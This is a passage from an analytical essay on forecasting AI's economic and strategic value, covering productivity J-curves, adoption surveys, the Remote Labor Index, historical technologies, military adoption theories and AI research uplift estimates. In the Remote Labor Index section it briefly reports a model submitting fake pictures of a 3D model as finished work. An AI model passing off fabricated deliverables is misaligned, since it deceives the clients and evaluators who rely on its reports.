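According to the Goldman research in the previous section, firms are reorganising work around AI more slowly than they did for computers in the 1990s, while spending on AI hardware has soared. Many people take this to mean that the gains from AI are delayed. The J-curve model also implies that the weak productivity figures so far are more accurate than they seem. Firms that have not begun to reorganise are diverting few workers to it, so hidden investment is only slightly reducing their measured output.

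The dip may therefore still be ahead. If firms start to reorganise in earnest in 2028, measured productivity could weaken just as AI begins to change how they work. A forecaster who expects this should not also use the J-curve to explain any weakness in the 2024 or 2025 figures, because a reorganisation that had not yet begun cannot have lowered output in those years.

### A dip before a boom and a dip before nothing

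One objection to the J-curve is that it can excuse any bad result, since productivity can fall either because a boom is coming or because a firm has spent money on a technology that does not work. In the example at the start of this section, the firm with a useful redesign is hard to distinguish early on from the firm with a worthless one. Their figures are identical in year 2, and in year 3 their measured TFP is 0.82 and 0.80, a difference that ordinary changes in orders would hide.

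When the redesign ends, the successful firm's productivity rises above its starting level and stays there, while the unsuccessful firm's only returns to that level. Recovering to the starting level is not evidence of a J-curve, since any firm that stops diverting its workers will recover that far. The best test would follow firms from the date they adopted AI, including those that later closed, and check whether output per hour ends up above its original path. McElheran and colleagues come close to this test, but their data lack adoption dates and firms that closed.

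Forecasters can look for evidence of the asset before it raises output. Job descriptions like those Babina and colleagues used show whether firms are building lasting knowledge. A new process that continues after the consultants leave and the project budget ends is also a good sign. Reversals are a bad sign. McElheran and colleagues mention the Swedish payments company Klarna, which replaced many employees with chatbots and then had to hire people back because the quality was poor. Share prices are little help, because they rise with investors' hopes whether or not a firm is building the asset.

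Forecasters can also check whether firms have invested enough to produce the claimed boom, because the payoff from hidden investment is proportional to its size. If American firms diverted 2% of their output to AI-related reorganisation in each of four years, they would have built hidden assets worth 8% of a year's output. The 2% figure is generous, since their AI budgets are a fraction of 1% of revenue. At a return of 15% a year, those assets would raise output by 1.2%. A 10% rise from the same investment would require a return of 125% a year. A forecaster who expects 10% must therefore expect AI to become much better or cheaper, and the productivity dip is not evidence that it will.

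## Does slow uptake show slow institutions or a weak technology?

Four years after ChatGPT's launch, American workers say that AI saves them about 2% of their hours. One explanation is that companies, hospitals and courts take decades to absorb any new technology, however good. Another is that AI still cannot do most of what people are paid to do. Both fit today's numbers, but they lead to different forecasts. If institutions are the obstacle, a better model will change little for years, whereas if AI lacks abilities that matter, use could rise steeply once a model acquires them.

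### The case for slow institutions

The best-known case for slow institutions comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. In a 2025 guide to their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. But they think a better model speeds up only the start of the long process that changes an economy. After companies build a model, they build useful products around it, people learn to use those products, and organisations and laws eventually adapt.

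In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan lists a speed limit for every stage and expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". He and his co-author give air traffic control as an example of the last stage, since it still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite obvious drawbacks. They also argue that earlier technologies have already sped up much of the work that software can speed up, and that AI often does not affect the remaining bottlenecks, such as regulation.

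None of this requires AI progress to slow down. Interest in the essay surged in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor told their new supporters that neither a weak release nor a breakthrough was a good reason to change their minds about the argument. Testing it therefore requires looking at what people do with the models rather than at news about them.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, is very optimistic about AI but reaches a similar conclusion. He writes in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) that the stronger AI gets, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you". *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) gives the example of drugs. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for new drugs, patients still have to wait for the regulator to approve them. Suppose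 discovery takes one year, and testing and approval take nine. Making discovery ten times as fast shortens the total from 10 years to 9.1, and making it a hundred times as fast shortens it only to 9.01.

He also expects the slow parts of the economy to grow in importance. When some goods become cheap, a larger share of spending goes to sectors that have not become more efficient, such as government and education, and those sectors will be slow to use AI well. He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. In a keynote posted in June 2026 in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits*, he still expected growth to rise from about 2% to 2.5%. Few people would notice that in a single year, but after 30 years the economy would be about 16% larger than without AI.

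### The case for missing abilities

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that people blame slow institutions to avoid admitting what AI cannot do, and he calls this explanation "cope for missing capabilities". He points out that companies hire people all the time, although hiring is slow and risky because they can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones and a new employee needs months to become useful. He thinks an AI with a person's abilities would be much easier to take on, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and the company could make as many copies as it liked of one that had proved itself. He also quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who says that skilled immigrants find a place in an economy immediately, without waiting for it to reorganise around them.

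Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. Patel argues that if AI could replace them, companies would be spending trillions on it, but in late 2025 the AI developers' revenue was about four orders of magnitude too small. He concludes that the models lack something important, which he thinks is the ability to learn on the job. At a dinner, a biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. But Patel argues that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for every small part of their job in every laboratory.

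Patel's best evidence comes from his own business. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, his interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, he describes asking models to choose the best clips from a transcript. Their work is about a seven out of ten, but he cannot coach them to improve as he would a new employee. He still hires people, even though he wants the models to work and has no legal department to slow him down.

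The comparison with immigrants supports less than Patel suggests. It is a good argument that human-level AI does not exist yet, and Amodei agrees in the same interview that it does not. But today's tools are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so a company could be making poor use of them even if none is ready to replace an employee.

Access is also a bigger problem than Patel allows. The commentator daveshap, in *Dwarkesh Patel is WRONG about the "Output Gap"*, points out that security departments worry about agents that can read every message in a company. Companies have procedures for giving a person limited permissions, but most do not yet have them for software agents. AI should be easy to hire because it can read so quickly, but it needs permissions that companies are reluctant to give.

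### The case that AI is already spreading fast

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes that uptake is slow. It argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious ones. To buy a prediction tool, a hospital had to hold long meetings, make an official decision and train its doctors, but a doctor can now type a treatment plan into ChatGPT without asking anyone. The essay cites a study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used it at least several times a week. Because AI is general and responds to plain language, people can fit it into their work as they would a new assistant.

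Amodei takes a position between this view and Cowen's. He says that models' capabilities are growing fast and that their use is also growing fast, but some way behind. He expects AI to spread "much faster than any previous technology", but with limits. Claude Code is easy to install, yet individual developers and young startups adopt it many months before a large food company does. The large company needs approval from its legal and security teams, and someone has to explain the purchase to lower-level managers.

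AI can do part of this integration itself. Amodei gives the example of old software that a company must rewrite before it can use a model's code. The model can do the rewriting, he says, "but I have to tell the model to do that". AI companies also still rely on people for this work. Narayanan and Kapoor note that OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to adapt its tools. If those teams shrink while the number of customers grows, that would be good evidence that AI has started to do the work itself.

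### AI and the personal computer

Comparisons with computers usually show AI spreading faster. Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's launch. The internet took two years to reach 20%, and the personal computer took three. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that generative AI reached about 53% adoption within three years, again faster than either.

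AI's lead over the personal computer is smaller at work. An early draft of Bick and colleagues' study of generative AI found that workers had adopted it as fast as the personal computer, while the published version found that they had adopted it faster. The published version puts weekly use at work in late 2024 at 27%, compared with 23% in the draft, so a revision of four percentage points was enough to change the conclusion.

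AI's fast adoption compared with the personal computer's is less impressive given the difference in price. IBM's first personal computer cost at least $1,565 in 1981, while anyone with a phone can use a chatbot for free. Someone who buys an expensive machine has probably thought about what to do with it. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* also shows that technologies have spread more quickly over time, so almost any recent product would look fast beside one from 1981. The AI Futures Project replies that what users will pay for AI, which is also growing unusually fast, might be the simplest measure of how much it matters to them.

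A forecaster who extended either ChatGPT's first two months of growth or its slower growth over the following year would have been badly wrong. A popular chart shows that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, sooner than Instagram or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly object that two months of buzz only shows how many people are curious, and they point out that a year later ChatGPT had grown to only about 200 million users. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and the company reported 1.2 billion in September 2026.

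### Tasks on which AI already works

Everyone in this dispute agrees that people make little use of AI for work it does badly, but they disagree about work it does well. If AI's missing abilities explain its slow uptake, we would expect people to use it wherever it is clearly good enough.

ChatGPT offered a simple test of this. In late 2024 OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering and did much better on hard questions. Almost a year later, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, less than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Then GPT-5 began switching to thinking automatically. According to Altman's figures from that month, daily use rose from less than 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among paying subscribers.

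Free users had only limited access to these models at first, which partly explains the low figure. But most subscribers did not use them either, even though they could choose them from a menu and no law or security department prevented them. They probably did not know what the option was for, or found the answers too slow. This is evidence against the idea that people quickly use whatever works. It also shows that a software update can remove some barriers in a week, which is hard to reconcile with the view that adoption takes decades.

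Radiology is a harder case. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that demand for radiologists is still expected to grow for decades, although nobody has identified an ability in which they beat AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Patel could reply that AI lacks whatever else the job contains. Both may be right, since the line between a missing ability and a slow institution can be partly a matter of definition. For example, if a hospital needs someone to take legal responsibility for a diagnosis, that could be seen as a limit of the software or of the law.

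It is unclear even how many doctors use AI. A survey by the American Medical Association, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, found that 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The AI Futures Project cites a study from about the same time in which 76% used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The two surveys must have reached different doctors or asked about very different things, so neither figure helps much in deciding whether medicine is slow to adopt AI.

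Differences between similar users are better evidence. The same models are on sale in Europe and the United States, yet *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds large gaps in use between the two and among European countries. The mix of workers and firms accounts for an important share of the gaps. Use is also closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage AI. Within the United States, as an earlier section showed, who the worker is explains four times as much of the variation in use as the task alone. Better-managed firms may have more work that suits AI, so these links do not prove that management causes use. But the models' ability can't explain differences between people who have the same models and the same tasks.

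Firms that use AI often confine it to a few areas. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of American firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions in the winter of 2025–26, most often sales and marketing. Among firms whose workers used AI, 65% limited them to three or fewer tasks. Either slow institutions or a weak technology could explain this, since a firm may stop at three functions because it has not looked for more uses or because AI does not help in a fourth.

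### Firms that reorganise

A field experiment on 515 fast-growing startups from around the world separates these two explanations (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026, *Mapping AI into Production*). According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, every firm received access to leading models, credit to spend on them and technical training. Randomly selected firms also received case studies of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general business practice.

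The startups that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI, mainly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue of the others. They sought 39.5% less outside investment, and their demand for labour did not change. Both groups had the same tools, so the difference came from knowing where to use them.

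The revenue figure doesn't show what a typical firm gained, because the gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. Suppose 100 startups without the case studies earn $100,000 between them, and 100 startups with the case studies earn the same, except that two of them each land an extra contract worth $45,000. The second group's revenue is 1.9 times as high, although 98 of its firms gained nothing. One startup in the experiment did go from no revenue to $40,000, with four customers, during the ten-week programme. The increases in tasks and customers suggest that the benefit was more widespread than in this example, but a forecaster should not expect a typical firm to double its sales by reading case studies.

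The experiment is still the best evidence that current AI can do more than most of its users get from it, which is a reason not to blame low gains on the technology alone. It also doesn't support a forecast that larger gains will take decades, since a few case studies had measurable effects within ten weeks. But startups have no old routines to give up, and an earlier section showed that older factories lost the most when they adopted AI, so a bank would probably need much longer.

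MIT Sloan describes a two-year study of two larger organisations, an academic medical centre and a corporate law firm. Both gave their staff a secure place to experiment with AI. The medical centre now uses 141 AI applications, and the law firm uses three. The researchers found no meaningful difference in readiness, regulation or how well AI suited the problems, and they attribute the gap to the medical centre's support for staff who experiment. Two organisations are too few to establish the cause, and the medical centre's 141 applications could be worth less than the law firm's three. But the models were similar, so they can't explain a difference this large.

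New firms may also grow at the expense of old ones that do not adapt. Kim and Koning's *AI-Native Firms* (2026) finds that startups built around AI are 25% smaller than other startups of the same age and industry, at comparable valuations. They employ more engineers and fewer managers and entry-level workers. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) points out that surveys of workers would understate such a change. If ten firms each need 100 workers to make 100 units, and a newcomer makes 100 units with 20 workers and AI, the newcomer employs 2% of the workers but makes 9% of the output. Valuations reflect investors' hopes, though, and nobody has yet shown newcomers taking market share on this scale.

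### The Remote Labor Index

A survey measures the tools people had in the month they answered it. This matters little for most technologies, which barely change in a few months, but it matters a great deal for AI. The clearest illustration is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which tests whether AI agents can complete paid freelance work.

The index tests AI agents on 240 real projects by 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and audio production. The typical project took a professional 11.5 hours, and together they were worth more than $144,000, or about $600 each. An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Human judges compare the result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable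 client would accept it.

In October 2025 the best agent passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects.

Those scores can turn a sensible refusal into a mistake within months. Suppose a client would need 11.5 hours to do a project herself. If she tries AI, she spends two hours writing instructions and checking the result, and if it fails she does the whole project by hand. With a success rate of p, her expected time is

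2 + (1 − p) × 11.5 hours

She saves time only if p is above 2/11.5, or about 17%.

| Date | Best agent | Projects completed | Her expected hours with AI | Hours by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 13.2 | 11.5 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 8.8 | 11.5 |

Over the first nine months, success rates rose more than sixfold, and the client was still right not to use AI. By November it would save her almost three hours per project. Usage data up to July would show no interest from clients like her, which would accurately reflect the tools of the time. But anyone who concluded that clients resist change, or that AI is useless for such work, would forecast the next year poorly. Because people compare AI with doing the job themselves, small improvements can leave use unchanged for a long time and then change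 it suddenly.

The two hours of checking matter as much as the success rate. According to 新智元, the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale AI, tried replacing human judges with AI, but the AI judges overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. In one project GPT-5.5 had submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the model. If checking took the client five hours instead of two, AI would need a success rate of 43% to be worth using, and she would still be better off working by hand. She also can't avoid failures by choosing short projects, because on this test the projects that take people longest were not reliably the hardest for AI.

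Part of the improvement came from how the testers ran the models. In July they added a second agent that checked the work like a demanding client and sent it back for corrections, and they allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5, compared with $50 for other models. An ordinary user who types a request into a chatbot would not get the same success rate. Fable 5 completed only 218 of the 240 projects because American export controls interrupted the test, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the other 22.

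### When better models do not bring wider use

Use of AI may stay the same after models improve for reasons other than inertia. Most jobs do not consist of well-described projects. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65% of the criteria, on average, on tasks that staff at their research group do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Someone still has to find and fix the rest, which may take longer than doing the task from scratch. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two newest, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

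Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but adds that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs. Uptake also depends on people noticing that a tool has improved. Someone who wasted two hours on a failed AI project in October 2025 may not try again for a year, and would meanwhile appear in surveys as having rejected AI.

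Use among American workers in general has not jumped so far as models have improved. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the best score on the index rose from 2.5% to 16.1%, but time savings in the Harvard tracker stayed between 2.1% and 2.2% in every wave of 2026 up to August. Hours assisted fell in August. Surveys disagree even about the direction of use at work. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that Gallup and the tracker's team report a rise while another group reports a decline. By its own measure, 62% of people used generative AI at work or at home in May 2026, but only a quarter of those users did so every day.

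Spending on AI, however, has grown quickly. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026). In his interview with Amodei, Patel put the world's wages at more than $50 trillion a year, which is about 9,000 times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the autumn of 2025 and about 740 times its annualized revenue a year later. By Patel's own measure, the abilities AI lacks are arriving quickly. He had also predicted that AI developers would earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without automating all knowledge work, and they may reach that level sooner.

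Averages can stay flat while revenue soars if a small group of heavy users accounts for most of the growth. Software developers are the obvious candidates, since they can install an agent themselves and test whether its code works. Some of the spending was also the padding described earlier, which barely shows up in worker surveys. The evidence therefore supports a jump in use where results are easy to check and workers can act alone, but not yet elsewhere.

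The freelance market should show the effect of better models early, because clients there pay by the project and have no staff to retrain. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand is shifting as AI use grows. Projects that involve AI have larger budgets and more hours. OpenAI sells the tools, and clients may be using AI for bigger projects, so this does not show that AI made any project more valuable. It does suggest that clients are changing what they buy, which averages from worker surveys would not show.

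### Technologies that never recovered

Electricity and computers were adopted slowly at first but became very valuable, and people remember them for that reason. Technologies that started slowly and stayed small rarely appear in forecasts, so a forecaster who learns only from famous cases will conclude that slowly adopted technologies always become valuable.

The research company Gartner publishes a yearly chart of new technologies called the hype cycle, in which excitement about a technology peaks, falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recovers as people find good uses for it. The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed the charts since 2000 in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Of more than 200 technologies, only a handful had moved along the curve roughly as predicted, and more than 50 had appeared on the chart for a single year. The Economist's *Artificial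 intelligence is losing hype* (August 2024) estimated that about a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out.

These figures are rough because Gartner's editors choose what goes on the chart, sometimes rename old ideas, and include minor products alongside major ones. Even so, if roughly six in ten disappointing technologies stay disappointing, the fact that electricity also spread slowly is a weak argument for any particular technology, since the failures were slow too.

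The Segway, a two-wheeled electric scooter, shows how a forecaster could have distinguished slow institutions from a weak technology. Its inventor, Dean Kamen, unveiled it in December 2001 and expected to be making 10,000 a week within a year. By September 2003 the company had sold about 6,000 in total. Supporters could blame institutions, because many places did not allow motorised vehicles on pavements. But more than 30 American states changed their rules to allow it, and sales stayed low, which was the best evidence that the product itself was the problem. When production ended in 2020, total sales were about 140,000, the number Kamen had hoped to make in 14 weeks.

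Hospitals had good reason to hesitate over one early use of AI. The software company Epic sold a tool that predicted which patients would develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests. In practice, according to a passage by Narayanan and Kapoor that the AI Futures Project quotes, it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital that refused to buy it would have been right, even if it looked slow to adopt AI. The AI Futures Project says there is still no good tool of this kind, but considers the example outdated because doctors have moved on to chatbots.

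Strong early sales can also mislead. According to the market researcher NPD Group, 3D televisions accounted for 23% of American spending on televisions in 2012 and 8% in 2016. LG and Sony, the last large manufacturers to make them, stopped in 2017. Many buyers had chosen a good television that happened to have 3D, so the sales figures included people who rarely used the feature. Counting licences for office software that now comes with an AI assistant creates the same problem.

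Early collapses in use can mislead forecasters too. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, which gained users even faster than ChatGPT in 2023 and then became "something of a dud". Its daily use did fall steeply within weeks, but Meta reported more than 400 million monthly users by August 2025. A forecaster who dismissed it after the collapse would also have been wrong.

AI has already passed the point at which most failed technologies stopped. More than half of American adults use it, almost 90% of users come back every week, and businesses that signed up by mid-2025 were using it far more nine months later. It is very unlikely to fail as the Segway did. The base rate for past technologies is more useful for judging how large AI's effect will be, since most technologies that survive never become as important as electricity.

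Narayanan's slides offer the internet as a possible model for AI. Most knowledge work now depends on the internet, yet he judges its effect on productivity to have been small. The late 1990s boom suggests the effect was somewhat larger than that, but growth had slowed again by 2005. If AI follows the same path, nearly everyone will use it, but the weak productivity figures will have been a better guide to its economic value than the high adoption figures.

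## What can early use say about AI's strategic value?

Even if AI raises output as modestly as the internet did, its strategic value (what it adds to a state's power or to an AI developer's lead over its rivals) could still be very large. Nuclear weapons would seem worthless if judged by how often armies use them, since no country has used one in war since the United States dropped two in 1945.

Strategic value also depends on how a state compares with its rivals. If two rival states each become 2% more productive, both are richer but neither has gained on the other. A forecaster therefore needs figures for both sides, but most of the good adoption data cover the United States.

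### Power through everyday use

Adoption surveys matter most to forecasters who accept political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that spreading a general-purpose technology widely through an economy does more for national power than inventing it first. In testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, Ding (2023) says that if a country adopts such a technology more thoroughly than its rivals, its economy can grow faster than theirs for a long time, and that this has historically been central to the rise and fall of great powers.

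Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* argues that a country's power depends on how widely its economy uses new technologies, whereas the older view is that power goes to whoever dominates the newest industries. In the late 19th century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across American industry, which large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers made possible. In the 1980s Japan overtook American companies in industries such as memory chips, yet the United States stayed ahead because its firms made wider use of computers.

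On this theory, the gap in AI use between the United States and Europe matters even though both can buy the same models. According to Lawfare, Ding also argues that China is much worse at spreading technology than people usually assume. If so, counting leading Chinese laboratories would overstate how much power China will gain from AI.

The effect is slow, however. If workers in one country save 2% of their hours with AI and workers in a rival country save 1%, the one-time difference is about 1% of output, which would not change the balance between two great powers. If the first country instead grew half a percentage point faster every year, it would gain about 10% on its rival in 20 years. Four years of adoption data can show which country is ahead, but not whether it will keep growing faster for 20 years.

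The evidence for Ding's theory comes from a few industrial revolutions, and America's rise also owed a great deal to its population and natural resources. Ding himself told the senators that his argument applies less to military power, control of supply chains and national prestige, where it may be right to look at innovation first.

### Money and reorganisation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz has a different theory for military power, called adoption capacity. It holds that two requirements for adopting a military innovation determine how fast it spreads and who gains from it. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) applies the theory to AI.

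One cost is financial. If the equipment is expensive and only armed forces need it, as with stealth aircraft, few countries can copy the first adopter, so its lead lasts. Commercial technology spreads faster, because companies everywhere have their own reasons to build it. Railways helped armies move quickly in the 19th century, but merchants wanted them too, so no country kept a railway advantage for long.

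The other obstacle is organisational. An innovation is hard to adopt if it changes what a military sees as its main task or threatens the people with the highest status, such as fighter pilots. This obstacle can be greatest for the strongest military, which has the most invested in the old way of fighting. By the middle of the 19th century every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them.

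Training an advanced AI model takes a great deal of computing power, which favours rich states, but the finished model is software that others can run far more cheaply, copy or steal. Horowitz contrasts two military uses of AI by how much they disrupt the organisation. Software that sorts drone footage, as in the US military's Project Maven, is easy to adopt because it threatens nobody's career. Replacing a few expensive crewed aircraft with swarms of cheap drones would be harder because it would change which officers rise to the top.

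This implies that early figures on military AI will mostly reflect the uses that require the least change, since those meet the least resistance. Forecasters may learn little from these figures about who will manage the harder changes, which Horowitz expects to matter most.

### Aircraft carriers between the wars

In 1918 the Royal Navy completed HMS *Argus*, the first aircraft carrier with a flight deck along its whole length. The British had the best battleship fleet in the world and, according to Horowitz, saw carriers mainly as a way to launch aircraft to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies came to treat the carrier as a mobile airfield that could attack on its own. Horowitz attributes this to the fact that they were rising naval powers with less invested in battleships.

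The British view was reasonable at first. Aircraft of the early 1920s had short ranges and carried light loads, and few, if any, had sunk a warship in battle. Someone who judged carriers in 1922 by what they could do then would have been right about their value at the time.

The American navy learned more by practising. Its first carrier, USS *Langley*, was a converted coal ship that entered service that year with about a dozen aircraft. From 1925 its crews, under Joseph Reeves, learned to park aircraft on the deck after landing instead of taking each one below, which made landings much quicker. Within a few years the same slow ship was operating around 40. British carriers kept stowing their aircraft below deck. In the 1930s the American carrier *Ranger*, at about 14,500 tons, could carry more than 70 aircraft, while the British *Courageous*, at more than 22,000 tons, carried 48.

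Personnel rules mattered as much as deck routines. The Royal Air Force controlled the Royal Navy's aircraft from 1918 until 1939, so the navy's aviators had divided loyalties and uncertain careers. In the United States, a 1926 law allowed only officers qualified in aviation to command carriers, which gave ambitious officers a reason to qualify.

A fleet exercise in January 1929 shows how hard the results were to interpret. The carrier USS *Saratoga* left the main fleet with one cruiser as escort and launched a surprise mock attack on the Panama Canal at dawn. The umpires ruled that the attack had succeeded, but also that the *Saratoga* had been sunk three times by the end of the day. Supporters of carriers and battleship admirals could both cite the exercise accurately, one group for the raid and the other for the sinkings.

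When war began in Europe in September 1939, Britain had seven aircraft carriers, Japan six and the United States five. A forecaster who counted ships would have ranked the three navies' carrier strength almost backwards. The number of aircraft each ship could launch at once, the officers in command and the tasks carriers practised on their own were better guides, and a forecaster could have seen all three by the early 1930s.

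In November 1940, 21 slow British biplanes from a single carrier put three of Italy's six battleships out of action in the harbour at Taranto. The British navy had done the least to reorganise around carriers, but it carried out the first decisive carrier raid on a battle fleet. Thirteen months later, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with six carriers and about 350 aircraft. Britain could carry out a raid like Taranto, but it could not have fought the Pacific war that followed, in which carrier fleets sank each other's ships without coming within sight of one another.

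Need may explain part of the difference between the navies. The United States and Japan expected to fight across an ocean with few airfields, while Britain expected to fight near Europe, within reach of land-based aircraft. But need alone is not enough. Horowitz notes that the Soviet Union tried to master carrier warfare for decades and failed, and that China was only beginning to become competent after about 20 years of work.

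### What counts of military users leave out

In early 2026 the US Defense Department reported that more than a million people had used GenAI.mil, the chatbot service it had opened to its roughly three million personnel in December 2025. Like the loosest question in the worker surveys, this figure counts anyone who has used the service at all. It does not measure whether any unit now fights or plans differently, and it omits AI built into weapons and most secret uses.

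A small group of users may matter more to AI's strategic value than a much larger one. A 2024 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology looked at the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had spent years practising with the Maven Smart System, a targeting system that grew out of Project Maven. It found that about 20 people could match the work of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Those 20 people would make up 0.002% of a million users.

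Sensors and communications also improved in those 20 years, so AI does not account for the whole difference. The corps built its skill in exercises, where the enemy does not jam signals or plant decoys as a real one would. Choosing targets faster is also worth little to an army that is short of ammunition. But unlike a total of users, the study describes a change in how the corps works, which is the kind of evidence to look for under Horowitz's theory.

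### Value from rare uses

Some uses don't need a large organisation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within the first weeks of a project to fix them. Finding flaws used to be the slow part of defending software, but now repairing them is. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI model could compromise the institute's hardest simulated company network, which had no active defenders, for a median cost of $168.

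Neither result would visibly change hours assisted or an AI company's revenue. Their strategic value depends on who has access to the model and whether defenders repair their systems before attackers find the same flaws. If both sides get the ability at once and defenders act quickly, the balance between them may hardly change. To forecast this kind of value, a forecaster has to look at tests of what AI can do, because the value may appear before there is any pattern of use to measure.

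### Eight times as much code

For an AI developer, the most valuable use of AI may be to build better AI. Software engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code by May. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures lines of code, not their value.

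Kwa, in his note for METR, asks how much more research the eightfold rise implies. He assumes that researchers spent half their time writing code before AI, that AI helps with nothing else, and that people divide their time to get the most research done. In the simplest version of his model,

U = M^s

where U is the factor by which a researcher's total output rises, M is the factor by which code output rises and s is the share of time spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and s = 0.5, U is √8, or about 2.8.

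That version assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. Kwa shows that changing the elasticity makes surprisingly little difference.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in coding needed to explain eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Rise in a researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
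| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code and other work are poor substitutes, researchers who code faster shift their time to other work. Code output could then rise eightfold only if AI had sped up coding enormously, which would free a lot of time for the rest of the job. If code and other work are good substitutes, researchers shift their time to coding, and a modest speed-up is enough. The two effects nearly cancel out at a factor of eight.

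The result is much more sensitive to the share of time spent coding. If researchers coded for only 30% of their time before AI, the simple formula gives 1.9 instead of 2.8, and any share below a third gives less than 2. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the middle of what the people he asked found reasonable, and he says a fuller analysis should vary it.

Anthropic's eightfold rise in output per person may also partly reflect wordier code. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines of code per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4. A version of the model in which AI mostly speeds up unimportant code then gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the growth, because AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times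 the old level, and output then rose to 8 times that level within two quarters. He settles on an uplift of about 2.5.

His colleague Nate Rush accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one number. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and roughly half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. The same formula then gives an uplift of only 1.6. He also questions which employees the average covers.

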